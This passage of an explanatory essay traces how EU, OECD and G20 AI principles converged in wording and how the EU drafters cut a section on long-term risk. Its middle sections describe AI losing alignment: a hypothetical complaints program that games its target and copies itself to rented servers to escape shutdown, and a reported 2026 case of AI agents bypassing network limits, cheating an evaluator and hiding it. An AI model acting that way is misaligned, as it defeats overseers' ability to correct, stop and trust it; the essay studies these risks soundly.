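# How government AI principles converged on the same language and what they left out

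## What government AI principles are and how their wording can spread

Government AI principles are official statements of the values that people who build, buy or use artificial intelligence should respect. Governments, international organisations and armed forces published dozens of them between 2016 and 2022. They use much the same words to describe what AI should be: trustworthy, transparent, fair, robust, accountable and human-centred. Most contain little or nothing about AI systems that escape human control or pursue goals their makers never intended. That subject began to appear in summit declarations in 2023, and later in laws.

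### Principles, strategies, laws and standards

A principle document is an official text that states general values or requirements for AI. Many are short, with a handful of headings such as "transparency" or "accountability" and a sentence or paragraph explaining each. The issuer may be a ministry, a defence department, a government-appointed expert group, or an intergovernmental body such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies. Lawyers class most of these texts as soft law, meaning official commitments that guide behaviour but that nobody can enforce in court.

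A national AI strategy is broader than a set of principles, but can include one. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) divides a strategy into goals (what the government wants to achieve), approaches (the means, such as research funding or new rules) and principles (the values it promises to uphold). Canada published what many regard as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and Faveri and Bhasin found 95 by the end of 2025.

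Principle documents differ from laws, which courts and regulators can enforce, and from technical standards, which standards bodies write to turn an aim into requirements that an auditor can check. For example, firms adopt ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, voluntarily, but they must take specified measures to get the certificate. Principle documents have no such certificate. The principle "AI should be fair" doesn't specify who measures fairness, how they measure it, or what happens to a system that fails.

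The main texts, with a few later laws and codes for orientation, are these:

- April 2016: Japan puts draft principles for AI research and development to technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies.
- July 2017: Japan publishes a fuller version as draft guidelines for international discussion.
- April 2019: the EU expert group, a 52-member body that the European Commission set up in June 2018, publishes its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.
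- May 2019: the OECD adopts its Recommendation on AI.
- June 2019: the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, takes up principles drawn from the OECD text.
- February 2020: the US Department of Defense adopts five ethical principles for AI.
- October 2021: the NATO military alliance adopts principles of responsible use.
- November 2021: the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopt a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
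- November 2023: governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: the OECD revises its principles, and governments meeting in Seoul issue a declaration.
- June 2024: the European Union adopts the AI Act, a binding law.
- February 2025: the Paris summit ends with a statement that the United States and Britain decline to sign.
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes a code of practice for companies whose general-purpose models fall under the AI Act.
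- February 2026: India hosts the next summit, in New Delhi, which produces a further declaration.

### How one government's choice affects another's

For decades, political scientists have studied how policies spread, mostly looking at pensions, taxes and trade rules. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) give the standard definition in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy. They say policy diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's own decision. Their null hypothesis is that each government faced the same problem and reached its own answer independently.

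Diffusion is a process, while policy convergence is an outcome in which policies in different places become more alike. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, warns against treating either as proof of the other. Countries can adopt similar policies without any contact, and they can influence each other yet remain different, particularly when what spreads is vague. Gilardi uses the political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a model, which is a specific design such as Chile's private pensions, and a principle, which "charts an overall direction but not a specific course of action". Governments that borrow a principle tend to implement it in more varied ways than those that borrow a model, so identical wording in AI principles is weak evidence of identical practice.

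The literature groups the routes of diffusion under four headings.

Coercion is pressure from a powerful state or international organisation, typically through conditions attached to money or membership. The evidence for it is mixed, even where it seems obvious. Gilardi cites an estimate that the prospect of joining the EU explained about 40% of the variation in regulatory quality among the post-communist countries, but also studies that found no link between World Bank lending and pension reform. Simmons and colleagues ask anyone who alleges coercion to identify the powerful actor, show that it favoured the policy, and show how it applied pressure. They also allow for a softer form, in which a dominant country shapes the ideas and information that others work with. For AI principles, the obvious places to look for coercion are donor-funded projects, where an outside body pays for the drafting.

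Competition means governments adjust policy to attract capital or protect exports. A country that sells mainly coffee to Europe becomes more likely to sign an investment treaty after rival coffee exporters sign one, but not after steel exporters to North America do. The theory assumes that the policy has noticeable economic effects fairly soon, so it fits a nonbinding list of values badly. A related mechanism fits better. After California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers met them to keep selling there, and then had a reason to want similar rules elsewhere. Similarly, a government whose firms hope to sell AI in Europe might borrow European vocabulary.

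Learning means using other countries' experience to estimate what a policy will do. Before banning smoking in bars, a health ministry can look at cigarette sales in places that already have a ban. If learning drives adoption, measurable success in one country should raise the odds of adoption in the next. This explanation is hard to apply to the principles of 2019, because the G20 took up the OECD's text within weeks, before anyone could have known whether it worked. Governments may still have learned in a looser sense, from what political scientists call epistemic communities. These are networks of specialists who share beliefs about a problem and about what counts as evidence, and who pass those beliefs on to the officials they advise.

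Emulation is copying a policy because it seems proper or prestigious, without evidence that it works. Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett's later review, *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), traces this explanation to scholars who see expert communities and international organisations as the source of policy norms. Experts therefore feature in explanations of both learning and emulation, so having a well-known expert on a drafting committee does not show which of the two occurred.

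All four mechanisms can operate at once. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, examined antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of learning from earlier adopters, competition between nearby cities, imitation of bigger cities and coercion by state governments. A similar statistical test would be much weaker for AI principles, because there are only a few dozen texts, most of them from a span of about four years.

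The list of four mechanisms is also disputed. Gilardi (2016) sees consensus only on learning, emulation and competition, and *Theorizing policy diffusion* (Blatter, Portmann and Rausis, 2021) describes the usual set as widely accepted but patchy. The list's main weakness for studying wording is that it starts from governments making choices. Wording can also spread because the same person sits on two drafting committees and brings a favourite phrase from one to the other, or because two committees that never meet work from the same older document.

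### What each explanation would leave behind

Each of these explanations predicts somewhat different evidence in the published text and in the drafting record (drafts, minutes, membership lists, contracts and consultation responses).

| Explanation | Trace in the text | Trace in the drafting record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coercion | Wording that the stronger party is known to favour, sometimes with a duty to report back | A loan, grant or accession agreement that makes the text a condition |
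| Competition | Arguments about investment, exports or market access; publication soon after a rival's | Briefings that compare the country with named competitors |
| Learning | Borrowed wording with changes that respond to results elsewhere | Evaluations of earlier adopters, dated before the decision |
| Emulation | Close copying and appeals to international norms, with no discussion of results | Officials' statements that the country should join or match the leaders |
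| Same drafters | Shared phrasing already present in early drafts | Overlapping membership lists and meeting dates |
| Common source | Both texts closer to a third, older text than to each other | Citations of the older text in both processes |
| Independent choice | Stock phrases only, in a different order and structure | No contact, and separate local reasons for each item |

The drafting record matters because the evidence in the middle column is rarely enough to answer the question. The statistician Francis Galton described the underlying problem in 1889, when he commented on a paper that compared marriage customs across societies. He pointed out that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original" and not separate pieces of evidence. Likewise, twenty sets of principles that all call for transparency could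 reflect twenty separate judgements or a single judgement that was copied.

A longer shared passage is less likely to be a coincidence. "Transparent and accountable" was common administrative language long before AI policy existed, and two committees could easily arrive at it separately. Text reuse, the appearance of the same or nearly the same word sequences in two documents, is hard to attribute to chance when it extends to whole sentences. Even then, it does not show who copied whom, or whether both copied a third party.

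Copied mistakes are better evidence of copying. Gilardi retells a case from research on tax blacklists, the official lists of foreign tax havens. Venezuela's legislation referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and to consistency with the Mexican constitution. It also blacklisted Venezuela itself, because Mexico's list had included Venezuela. These mistakes leave no doubt that Venezuela copied from Mexico, but they don't show why. Venezuelan officials may have admired Mexico, been under outside pressure to produce a list quickly, or just been tired.

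Publication order can also be a poor guide to which text influenced which. The EU expert group began work in June 2018 and published in April 2019. An OECD expert group of more than 50 people met between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD adopted its principles that May. Although the EU text came out first, both groups were drafting for several months, and a phrase could have passed in either direction before either text was published. Faveri and Bhasin warn more generally that analysts who neglect timing risk mistaking coincidence for communication or coercion.

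### Loss of control and goal misspecification

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the current reference definition of loss of control. The report is the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. It uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must have the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access to do so. Experts disagree sharply about the likelihood. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that people will catch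 the problem through monitoring.

For example, a city office might let an AI program handle residents' complaints and give it passwords, a budget and permission to rent computing power. By the time the office tries to shut it down, the program could have copied itself to rented servers under accounts no employee can open, and still be closing cases.

Goal misspecification means giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers want, so that it follows its instructions and still does the wrong thing. Suppose the city office instructs the same program to keep the number of open complaints as low as possible. If the program closes complaints without answering them, the number falls even though no component has malfunctioned. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory case of the same problem, in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive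 to the people judging them, but their answers were correct no more often than before.

They distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Either fault can leave a capable system pursuing something nobody wanted. People can usually notice and correct the error, so neither fault is in itself a loss of control. The danger grows if the system can also hide what it is doing or resist correction.

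Definitions of loss of control still vary. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They treat passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by handing over so many decisions, as a separate category. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of the literature never explains what control is, and that enough disruption could cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, uses a broader definition in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It applies the term wherever humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. This definition does not require the situation to be permanent or hard to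 reverse.

The difference mattered in practice within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, between May and July AI agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at the developer OpenAI bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People stopped the activity, so the episode probably does not meet the February definition, but there is a fair case that control was lost for a time under the panel's wording.

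### Telling these risks from the failures that principles usually name

Principle documents mostly deal with bias, opacity, malfunction and misuse. The complaints program can have all four problems. It is biased if it gives worse service to residents who write in a minority language, and opaque if nobody can find out why it ranked one complaint below another. It malfunctions if a software fault deletes a week of messages. An official misuses it if he buries complaints about himself. The familiar remedies are better data, explanations, testing, security, and someone to hold responsible.

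A program that closes complaints unanswered to meet its target may pass every one of those checks. It can treat all residents equally badly, accurately explain each decision, run without faults and serve only authorised users. The problem is its objective. If the program also hides what it does from auditors, the checks become unreliable.

The categories do overlap. A badly chosen objective can produce bias, and Bengio and colleagues file loss of control under "malfunctions", though in a separate section from ordinary reliability problems. For reading official texts, a narrower question works better than the category names: *does the text address a system that works as built but pursues the wrong goal or resists correction, or only one that breaks or is misused?*

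Words such as "safe", "robust" and "reliable" do not pass this test on their own, because they apply equally well to ordinary machines such as lifts. Human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people monitor, correct or stop a system, is harder to judge. An off switch would help against a wrong goal as well as against a fault, but drafters who require one are assuming that it will work and that someone will know when to press it. Such a clause passes only in part. To pass fully, the text must show that the drafters considered a system whose objective is wrong, or one that might evade the people overseeing it.

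Not everyone would accept that line. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the OpenAI incident, which the UN panel treated mainly as a failure of model alignment, was a failure of corporate oversight for which established forms of liability exist. If so, a text with strong accountability rules already covers much of what matters, whether or not it mentions wrong goals. The objection has force as an argument about remedies, but a company can be liable for a system that pursued the wrong goal. Whether a text's drafters foresaw such a system is a separate question, which their drafts and final wording can help answer.

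## The European Union's ethics guidelines of 2019 and the section on long-term risk that was cut

The European Commission asked its expert group for ethics guidelines and a separate report with recommendations on policy and investment. The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. The draft had a section on long-term risks, with a footnote warning that an AI able to improve itself might lose its alignment with human values. In the final version, the group replaced that section with one short paragraph and a footnote about disagreement.

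The draft and final guidelines are both public, and several participants have described the argument over them. The draft's five ethical principles have a known source, so readers can trace the wording from earlier lists to the text that the Commission welcomed.

### How six lists became five principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in California. The institute says the organisers condensed a longer list of ideas, surveyed the attendees beforehand, and had small groups rework the wording at the meeting. They then polled everyone on each version and kept 23 principles, all with at least 90% support.

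The Asilomar list openly addresses AI that escapes control or has the wrong goals. Under one principle, designers of highly autonomous systems should ensure that the systems' goals match human values throughout their operation. The last five principles, grouped as longer-term issues, concern much more capable AI. Under these, people should not assume an upper limit on what future systems can do, and should apply strict safety and control measures to systems that improve or copy themselves. Under the final one, "Common Good", people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) only for the benefit of all humanity.

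AI4People, a project that began in February 2018 under a European institute for science, media and democracy, used this list as one of its six sources. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its committee of twelve experts. The other five lists came from the University of Montreal, the engineers' association IEEE, a committee of the British House of Lords, the Partnership on AI (whose members include companies, academics and campaign groups) and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), which advises the Commission. The European Group had pointed out in its statement that companies release many "autonomous" systems without supervision, and that these may do things their designers never foresaw.

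Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, counted 47 principles across the six lists, leaving out Asilomar's five items on research practice but including the five on longer-term issues. They compared all 47 with the four principles that medical ethicists commonly use: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's own choices) and justice (treat people fairly). They borrowed from medicine because they saw bioethics, like digital ethics, as having to deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. The four principles covered most of the material, and Floridi and colleagues added a fifth, explicability, which combines understanding how a system works with being able to hold someone responsible for it.

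This condensation preserved some of Asilomar's long-term items better than others. Under beneficence, Floridi and colleagues note that Asilomar and the House of Lords committee both speak of the "common good". In the Asilomar list, that is the title of the principle on superintelligence, but the paper's discussion of beneficence uses the phrase without mentioning superintelligence. The warning about future capabilities kept more of its meaning. "Capability Caution" appears in the heading of the section on non-maleficence, next to privacy and security, and the discussion there cites self-improving AI as a threat alongside an AI arms race. But these warnings appear only as examples of harm, not as principles, so a committee that borrowed the five principles without the surrounding discussion would lose them.

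In the paper's own section on human control, Floridi and colleagues worry about a different danger, that people will hand over too many tasks and decisions, become less able to monitor the systems that perform them, and let errors accumulate. Bengio and colleagues later classed this as passive loss of control. Floridi and colleagues also worry that fear or "misplaced concerns" could lead a society to use AI too little and miss its benefits.

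### How the principles reached the EU draft

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence acknowledged in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that it took its five principles from AI4People, which it credited with proposing and justifying them. The group explained that it did not write its own because it believed in "the benefits of convergence". It reasoned that a shared set of principles would include most of what earlier groups had proposed and clarify what they were all aiming at.

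*Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (Cowls and Floridi, 2018) set out a five-principle scheme on 19 June 2018, nine days before the EU group first met on 28 June. Floridi, the roboticist Raja Chatila, and the computer scientists Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi all co-wrote the AI4People paper and sat on the group. The group therefore got its wording both from shared drafters and from a text it openly cited. There is no sign of outside pressure, and the group could not have arrived at the wording independently.

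Competition between governments also influenced the guidelines, though mainly their overall theme. The group presented trustworthy AI as both an ethical and a commercial strategy, because people who trust AI will use more of it, which helps European firms. It hoped that ethics would inspire "a unique brand of AI" and let Europe position itself as a leader. These aims favoured a list of principles that businesses could adopt and advertise, though they did not require any particular list.

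The draft's account of non-maleficence leaves out Asilomar's principle of capability caution. It lists physical, psychological, financial and social harms, and discusses discrimination, manipulation, political polarisation and environmental damage. The principle of autonomy comes closer to addressing long-term risk because it includes freedom from "subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". But the draft explains this mostly in terms of consumers' rights, such as the right to know that one is dealing with an AI and the right to opt out.

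### What the draft contained on long-term risk

The draft covered long-term risks separately, at the end of its first chapter, where the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence listed five "critical concerns". Four were about uses of AI that already existed or were in development: identifying people without their consent, systems that pass as human, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, in section 5.5, was "Potential longer-term concerns". In a note at the top of that section, the group wrote that it had been "highly controversial" among the members, that they disagreed about how serious the concerns were, and that they wanted the public's views.

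The argument in section 5.5 is short. Current AI works only in specific domains. Looking further ahead, one can identify scenarios that are speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but that could do very great harm. Because risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability, the group proposed to keep these scenarios in view and spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them. It gave three examples, each with a footnote:

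- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that have experiences of their own. The footnote warns that building them could create large amounts of suffering, and that some might need rights.
- Artificial moral agents, which reach their own moral judgements and act on them. The footnote's concern is that people would no longer be clearly responsible for what happens.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. The footnote warns that it "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

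The last of these, footnote 20, describes how control could fail. Suppose the complaints program from the previous section could design a more capable successor, which then designed another. Its developers might have checked the original program's goals carefully, but they would not have checked those of the tenth version, and nothing guarantees that each version passes its goals on intact. The footnote calls this property "goal-permanence". Without it, the system could work at every step much as its developers intended and still end up pursuing a goal they did not choose. Footnote 20 therefore clearly passes the test for whether a text addresses wrong goals.

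It passes only for a distant kind of AI, though. The footnote excludes current systems and systems that gradually improve their internal models through experience. The main text also begins by saying that current AI needs trained scientists and engineers "to precisely specify its targets". But a precise target can still be the wrong one, as the complaints program's was. Section 5.5 covers the risk that a future AGI might drift from good goals, but it doesn't mention ordinary systems that have bad goals from the start.

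The section also had no practical consequences for developers. The draft derived ten requirements from its rights, principles and values, and planned a list of questions that developers could use to check their systems against the requirements. None of the ten was about long-term risk, though the one on human oversight called for stricter testing and governance as systems become more autonomous, and for systems to "continue to behave as intended" when they receive less feedback. These are sensible precautions against wrong goals, but the group did not present them that way.

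### What changed in the final text

The group rewrote much of the document in less than four months. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, recounts the changes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which she wrote in her own name.

| Element | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose; technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
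| Principles | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability | Respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
| Requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Conflicts between principles | A remark that no set method exists for resolving them | A section on trade-offs, with some rights exempt from balancing |
| Long-term risk | A section with three examples and four footnotes | A paragraph, with the examples in a footnote |

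Several of these changes answered public criticism. Commenters complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, so the group had a small legal team separate them, and "lawful" became a separate component. Others objected that people can meaningfully trust only other people, not machines. In response, the group added a passage explaining that trustworthiness also covers the people and organisations around the system. It also dropped the ambition of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because the same ethics should apply to all systems that Europeans use, wherever they are built.

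The group dropped beneficence from the list, a principle that was contested, according to Smuha, and under which AI4People had placed Asilomar's "common good". It also merged several requirements, combining human oversight with human agency and robustness with safety. In the final text, oversight ranges from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who supervises the system as a whole and can decide when to use it. The draft had tied the strictness of testing to how autonomous a system is, but the final version calls for stricter testing when a person can exercise less oversight. This addresses loss of control better, because even a fairly simple system can be hard to supervise if it acts quickly or on a large scale.

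The long-term section shrank to a paragraph near the end. It repeats the statement that engineers precisely specify the targets of today's AI and keeps the idea of preparing for "unknown unknowns" and for black swans, events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability. The draft had proposed investing in research to reduce the uncertainty, but the final version calls for regular assessments instead. The three examples are no longer in the main text, and the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its alignment was cut entirely.

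The examples remain only in footnote 76 of the final guidelines. According to that footnote, some people consider AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence or transformative AI to be possible long-term concerns, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". Superintelligence and transformative AI (AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution) are new to the list. But the footnote is much less informative than the one it replaced, because an official who read only the final version would learn that experts disagree about AGI but not what the worried ones think could go wrong.

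### Who wanted the changes

In *No red lines*, published in English by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta blame industry for much of the dilution. They count 23 of the group's 52 members as coming from companies, including Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and another three from trade associations, which brings industry's share to half. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations represented consumers or civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who sat on the group, told the journalists that it was too dominated by industry. The software company SAP had links to three members: an employee, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

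Their main evidence concerns "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out entirely. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, recalled that the group first asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define some. Their workshops produced candidates including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI that operates in disguise. Metzinger said industry representatives then pushed to delete the term throughout the document. Pachl gave a similar account and named the head of Digitaleurope, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, as a leading opponent. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

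The published draft of December 2018 supports part of this account. Its first four "critical concerns" closely match Metzinger's candidates for red lines, so the subjects were still there under a softer heading, which the group must have chosen before the public consultation began. Metzinger and Pachl are witnesses from different organisations, and what they describe would plainly have suited the companies. Their explanation for the loss of the red lines is therefore credible, even though Smuha's article gives no comparable account of industry pressure.

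Metzinger went too far when he said that the final guidelines contained no non-negotiable principles. Smuha quotes passages from them stating that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger has a better case if he means that the guidelines do not forbid particular uses. A company selling facial recognition can accept that dignity is absolute and then argue that its product respects it.

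Klöver and Fanta report that the strongest resistance to the section on long-term risk came from two academics, Dignum and Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The article includes no comment from either of them and does not identify its source for the threat, so this claim is less well supported than the one about red lines. The journalists write that the section "disappeared completely", but then quote the footnote that replaced it.

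Smuha neither names the opponents nor mentions a threat, but her account fits a dispute among experts better than one between industry and its critics. She writes that no subject caused as much discussion, and that members were still arguing about AGI and artificial moral agents in the last hour of their last meeting, in March 2019. She also writes that opinion on the most controversial points, including AGI, often did not divide along stakeholder lines. Smuha had a professional interest in presenting the process as fair, but this observation does not make anyone look better. It also agrees with Klöver and Fanta's report, since the two people they name were academics, as was Metzinger, who had helped to write the section and wanted to keep it.

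Floridi and Dignum's earlier work only hints at why they might have objected. The AI4People paper, which both co-wrote, warns that misplaced fears could hold back useful AI. It also treats self-improvement as a threat, so they evidently did not consider the topic outside AI ethics. Someone could hold both views and still think artificial consciousness and AGI were too speculative for a practical guide.

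The public was just as divided. More than 500 people and organisations commented during the six-week consultation, and Smuha cites AGI and artificial moral agents as the most blatant example of their conflicting views. Some wanted these concerns in the document, others wanted them out, and those who accepted them disagreed about how to describe them. The group therefore had no mandate from the consultation to expand or delete the section.

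The group's rules help to explain the compromise. It was to adopt documents by consensus and vote only if that failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, so a few determined people on either side could be hard to ignore. According to Smuha, members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but could not agree that AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The final wording closely follows that division, with the part nearly everyone could accept in the main text and the disagreement in the footnote. All 52 members signed, and nobody wrote a dissent.

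The group was also short of time. It had nine months for the guidelines and held nine meetings in person, while also starting work on its second report. With a deadline in March, members who could not settle a dispute about the future of AI had good reason to record their disagreement and move on. But the schedule does not explain why they cut footnote 20, since keeping it with a note about the disagreement, as the draft did, would have taken no longer.

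### The advice from Cambridge

Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose researchers work on threats to humanity's survival, might have been expected to defend the section. Its *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) notes that the centre's co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the group's 52 members. Two of the centre's researchers also responded to the consultation.

In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield did not discuss AGI or section 5.5, although the group had specifically asked for comments on that section. They concentrated on deliberate misuse, drawing on an earlier report they had co-written about how criminals, terrorists and hostile states could exploit AI over the following five years. Their suggestions included mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, protection for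 whistleblowers, and red teaming, in which security experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also recommended describing AI as a technology with both good and bad uses instead of repeating the "robot apocalypse" story.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2019) states in its report on its own activities that this advice "helped influence" the guidelines. The final text gives that claim some support. Avin and Belfield had listed red teaming among the methods missing from the draft, and the final version recommends it, along with rewards for outsiders who report flaws. But other commenters may have proposed the same thing, and red teaming was already common in cybersecurity, so the idea may not have come from Cambridge.

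Avin and Belfield had also argued that robustness and safety were distinct from the other requirements and worked best as "stand-alone requirements". The group kept them separate from the rest but combined them under the heading "technical robustness and safety". The centre's advice made the guidelines somewhat stronger on security testing, which can also expose dangerous behaviour that nobody intended, but it had no effect on the passage about loss of alignment.

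### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger's criticism covered the whole exercise, not just the deletions. In an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of and the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy. Yet he also considered the guidelines the best text of their kind in the world, and wrote that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

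He used "ethics washing" to mean that companies take part in ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. Klöver and Fanta report that he believed politicians sometimes did the same. The group broke off its own discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time, and it had still not resumed the discussion when the guidelines came out. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who disagreed about the need for stricter laws, shared responsibility for the work on legislation.

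Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, that many existing EU laws already applied to AI, and that nobody had declared a pause on new ones. Her most persuasive point concerns the group's second report, published on 26 June 2019. In it, the group urged the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office.

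If the guidelines were meant to prevent a law, they failed. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the act bans some forms of social scoring, which is on Metzinger's list of red lines. The claim that the guidelines delayed legislation is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how quickly the EU would have acted without them.

The European Commission invited organisations to test the guidelines' assessment list, and in July 2020 the group published a revised version as a checklist for developers, with questions that follow the seven requirements. The paragraph on long-term concerns had never been part of any requirement, so a developer could complete the whole checklist without encountering footnote 76.

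## The OECD principles: the 2019 text, the G20 copy and the 2024 revision

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU expert group published its guidelines, the OECD adopted a shorter text, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI because governments approved it, whereas appointed experts had written and signed the EU guidelines. All 36 OECD members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

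An OECD recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The AI recommendation contains definitions, five principles for everyone involved with AI, and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. The 2019 principles did not mention AI systems escaping human control, and the definition of an AI system was based on the assumption that people choose its goals. The OECD changed the definition in November 2023 and the principles in May 2024.

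### Four meetings and a committee draft

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to find principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, starting in Paris on 24 and 25 September. A research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted one of the later meetings. The last was at the World Government Summit in Dubai, according to the World Governments Summit's *AIGO Expert Group Meeting in Partnership with OECD*.

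The committee of government delegates, not the experts, drafted the Recommendation, using the expert group's final paper. *Scoping the OECD AI principles* describes the experts' main products as a shared account of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle. The committee consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, and ministers adopted it in May.

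Governments also had a large share of the seats in the expert group. Of the 55 members on the OECD's list of participants, 31 came through national delegations and two from the European Commission. Business had four seats through its advisory committee, trade unions had two, and civil society and the technical community had three between them. The other 13 members were invited experts. In the EU group, by contrast, companies and trade associations held half the seats. Yet the OECD text was not noticeably bolder than the EU's, which suggests that industry pressure was not the main reason for leaving out loss of control.

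After the first meeting, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) restated its priorities in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It asked for "human-in-command requirements", including a right to an explanation, and for compulsory simulation and validation during AI testing. The EU guidelines use "human-in-command" as the name for one type of oversight. The OECD chose a vaguer phrase, asking for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" without explaining what a person should be able to determine. The unions did better on employment, because in the 2019 text the OECD mentions internationally recognised labour rights and asks governments to ensure a fair transition for workers.

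### Who sat on both expert groups

At least two people belonged to both the EU and OECD groups: Nozha Boujemaa, a research director at the French computing institute INRIA, who helped lead the OECD subgroup on the lifecycle of AI systems, and Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister. The OECD group's list also included two officials from the European Commission, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger. The Commission had set up the EU group and was coordinating its work. IBM had an employee on each group, Francesca Rossi on the EU's and Barry O'Brien on the OECD's.

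A phrase could therefore have passed between the groups without anyone publishing it first. But none of the people known to have fought over the EU's section on long-term risk is on the OECD list. Floridi, Dignum, Metzinger and Jaan Tallinn are all absent. Boujemaa and Kroplewski would have known about the dispute, but there is no evidence that either of them raised it at the OECD.

The OECD's invited experts included Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind, Google's sister company. Both had reason to think about very capable AI, since their employers had said publicly that they were trying to build AGI. The OECD could have asked them about control, but the membership list doesn't show whether either of them raised the subject.

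The timing limits what either group could have copied from the other. The EU group published its draft in December 2018, about two months before the OECD experts finished their work, so they could have read it. The final EU guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, more than three weeks after the OECD committee had approved its draft. Any similarity between the OECD draft and the seven EU requirements must therefore have come from the EU draft, from people with access to both processes, or from ideas already common at the time.

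### Five principles beside seven requirements

The table sets the headings of the 2019 OECD principles beside the closest headings in the final EU guidelines.

| OECD principle (2019) | Closest EU requirement | Shared terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | well-being |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; privacy and data governance; human agency and oversight | fairness |
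| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | transparency |
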